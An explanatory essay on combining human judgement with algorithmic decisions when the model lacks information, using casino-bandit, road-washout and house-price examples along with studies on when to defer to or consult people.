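In one thought experiment, a casino has two slot machines. Gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, though the gamblers don't realize this. The casino knows it and sets each machine to pay less to the people who are likely to choose it.

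| Gambler | Lights | Intended machine | Chance of winning there | Chance of winning on the other machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | Off | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| Drunk | Blinking | 1 | 20% | 40% |

All four situations are equally common. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time, and an inspector who assigns machines at random finds that both pay out 30% of the time. The two machines look equally good in either set of results. But gamblers who play the machine they did not intend to play win 45% of the time.

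Bareinboim and colleagues therefore have the gambler stop just before acting, and treat the intended action x as an input. The algorithm picks the action a with the highest expected reward for people with that intention:

argmaxₐ E[Yₐ | intended action = x]

where Yₐ is the reward from taking action a. The algorithm never learns who is drunk. In simulations of 1,000 plays, a standard learning algorithm lost about 150 wins compared with the best choices. The same algorithm lost 11 when it also received the intended action, and about one when it started with records of how people had done by following their inclinations. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) makes the same move for a broader set of problems and treats the human's action as an extra feature because it depends on information the model lacks.

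With the well-informed driver, the planner's best rule is to take whichever road the driver intends to take, which gives an average of 13 minutes. The nervous driver from the section on telling information from error hears about every washout, but also wants to detour on half of the trips when the road is clear. Suppose the planner also knows whether there has been a thaw. When there has been no thaw and the nervous driver wants to detour, the chance of a washout is 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%, which is just low enough to make the short road the better choice.

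| Who decides | Average trip |
|---|---|
| The nervous driver | 16.5 minutes |
| A planner that detours only after a thaw | 16.25 minutes |
| A planner that follows the driver after a thaw and otherwise takes the short road | 16.125 minutes |

The combination beats both the driver and the thaw rule, but only because it sometimes sends drivers into washouts they know about, which no driver would accept for long. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) makes a similar objection about medicine, where overruling a doctor's or patient's decision is often impossible or unethical. A brief reason from the driver would help more here than a better formula. If the driver said whether somebody had reported a washout, the planner could distinguish corrections based on knowledge from those based on nervousness and reduce the average to 13 minutes.

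People's answers may also become less reliable if the algorithm keeps overruling them. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) that someone who can't act on a preference has little incentive to state it or even think about it.

One solution is to let the human act first and have the algorithm take over later. The algorithm records the human's decisions until the switch, then uses them along with whatever else it can observe. The best time to switch can differ from case to case. With the right estimates, this can't do worse on average than leaving either in charge throughout, because the switch can also happen at the start or never.

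A trial of 630 patients with chronic back pain illustrates the method. The trial assigned treatments at random in two stages, three months apart, but didn't record what the physicians would have recommended. Its data are therefore enough to find the best rule based on patients' recorded data, but finding the best time to take over from a physician also requires data on what physicians choose for themselves.

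A delivery company could use the same approach when a washout lasts all day. The driver chooses the road for the first of ten runs, and the planner repeats that choice on the other nine. Every run is then as fast as if the driver had chosen the road each time. Repeating the first choice does no harm here, because the driver knew the state of the road when making it.

### When to ask for help

If a person can't watch every decision, the system needs a rule for when to consult one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies agents that can hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later. Each step under the expert's control carries a penalty. The agent masters its training tasks alone, then faces unfamiliar ones with an expert it has never worked with.

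One study compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. Some methods asked for help when the agent was unsure what to do, and others when the situation looked unlike its training. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, did surprisingly well. In the harder environments, most methods were far from the best achievable result. A decision rule trained directly in the test conditions usually did better if it received the agent's observations rather than only signals of the agent's confidence.

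In most of these environments, the simulated expert was better because it had trained on the new tasks. Choosing when to ask is harder if the expert is better because they know a hidden fact. If the planner's inputs are the same on every trip, so is its confidence, and it has no basis for choosing which days to ask about. It can only decide whether asking is worthwhile on average.

When the inputs do vary, it makes sense to ask about the cases where the decision is close. Chicago Booth describes simulations of admissions to a prison-diversion program in which human review helped most when the algorithm was uncertain whether to admit someone. It also explains that a correct review can cause harm, because when a reviewer rightly rejects a candidate, the place goes to the next person on the algorithm's list, who may be there because of another error. The simulated reviewers never made mistakes,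 so real ones would probably help less.

### Telling people what the model can't see

An easier option is to leave the decision to the human and tell them what information the model lacks. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, tested this with 664 people who predicted house prices. Participants saw a model's estimate and several facts about each house, including some the model had not received. They practiced on 12 houses with feedback, then predicted the prices of 12 more without it.

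Prompts about the missing facts made people more likely to combine the model's estimate with their own judgement, but did not make their predictions more accurate. People helped by the model predicted more accurately than the model alone, whether or not they saw prompts. Among people with less experience browsing for houses, mentioning the missing facts only during practice made predictions worse. Reminders during the task about which facts were missing reduced this harm.

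People can know that the model lacks a fact without knowing how much that fact should change the estimate. A delivery driver has an easier task, because a washout clearly calls for a detour. House prices depend on many facts at once, and the participants had only 12 practice houses to learn from.

Guo and Spiess propose that the algorithm should instead point out a few important facts about each case, without recommending anything, so that people can combine them with what they know. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts for each home cut errors by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also led to fewer errors than showing all 43 available facts. But the decision-maker in the simulation was a mathematical model with no private information, so this doesn't show that real people would use such facts well. Guo and Spiess also cite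 a review of 106 studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### Comparing the options

The best option depends on how often the decision comes up, who can answer in time, and what people are willing to have recorded.

| | Measure the variable | Ask what is missing | Use human judgement each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly equipment and upkeep | A few conversations, then the cost of obtaining the variable | A person's time whenever the system asks |
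| Delay | Little for each decision, but installation takes time | No help until the variable becomes an input | The system has to wait for an answer |
| Privacy | Minor for a road sensor, serious for a camera in a hospital room | An explanation may reveal something private | The person can give a judgement without the details behind it |
| If the human is absent | Keeps working | Keeps what it has learned, but can't ask about new gaps | Loses the information |

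The sensor saves 39 minutes of driving over ten trips and 390 over a hundred, at nearly the same cost, so it is more useful on roads with more deliveries. A road with two deliveries a month hardly justifies one, and a phone call would do if somebody in the village knows the answer. If the company wants to use driverless vans, it needs the sensor or the phone call, because there is no driver to make the judgement.

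Human judgement is most useful when nobody can name the variable or measure it well. A nurse who thinks a patient is "off" can record how worried she is without waiting for a camera that can detect what she noticed. Her rating also protects privacy better than a recording, because she can pass on her concern without entering what the patient's daughter told her. Inferring private facts from existing records, as FLAME does, avoids intrusive questions but can still attach a sensitive and possibly wrong label to a person.

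The planner must be able to tell a reassuring answer from no answer, whichever source it uses. If the driver is off sick and the planner treats silence as agreement, it will take the short road every time and average 25 minutes. The same happens if the sensor breaks and stops raising alarms. A planner that detects that the information is missing can go back to the detour and average 20 minutes.
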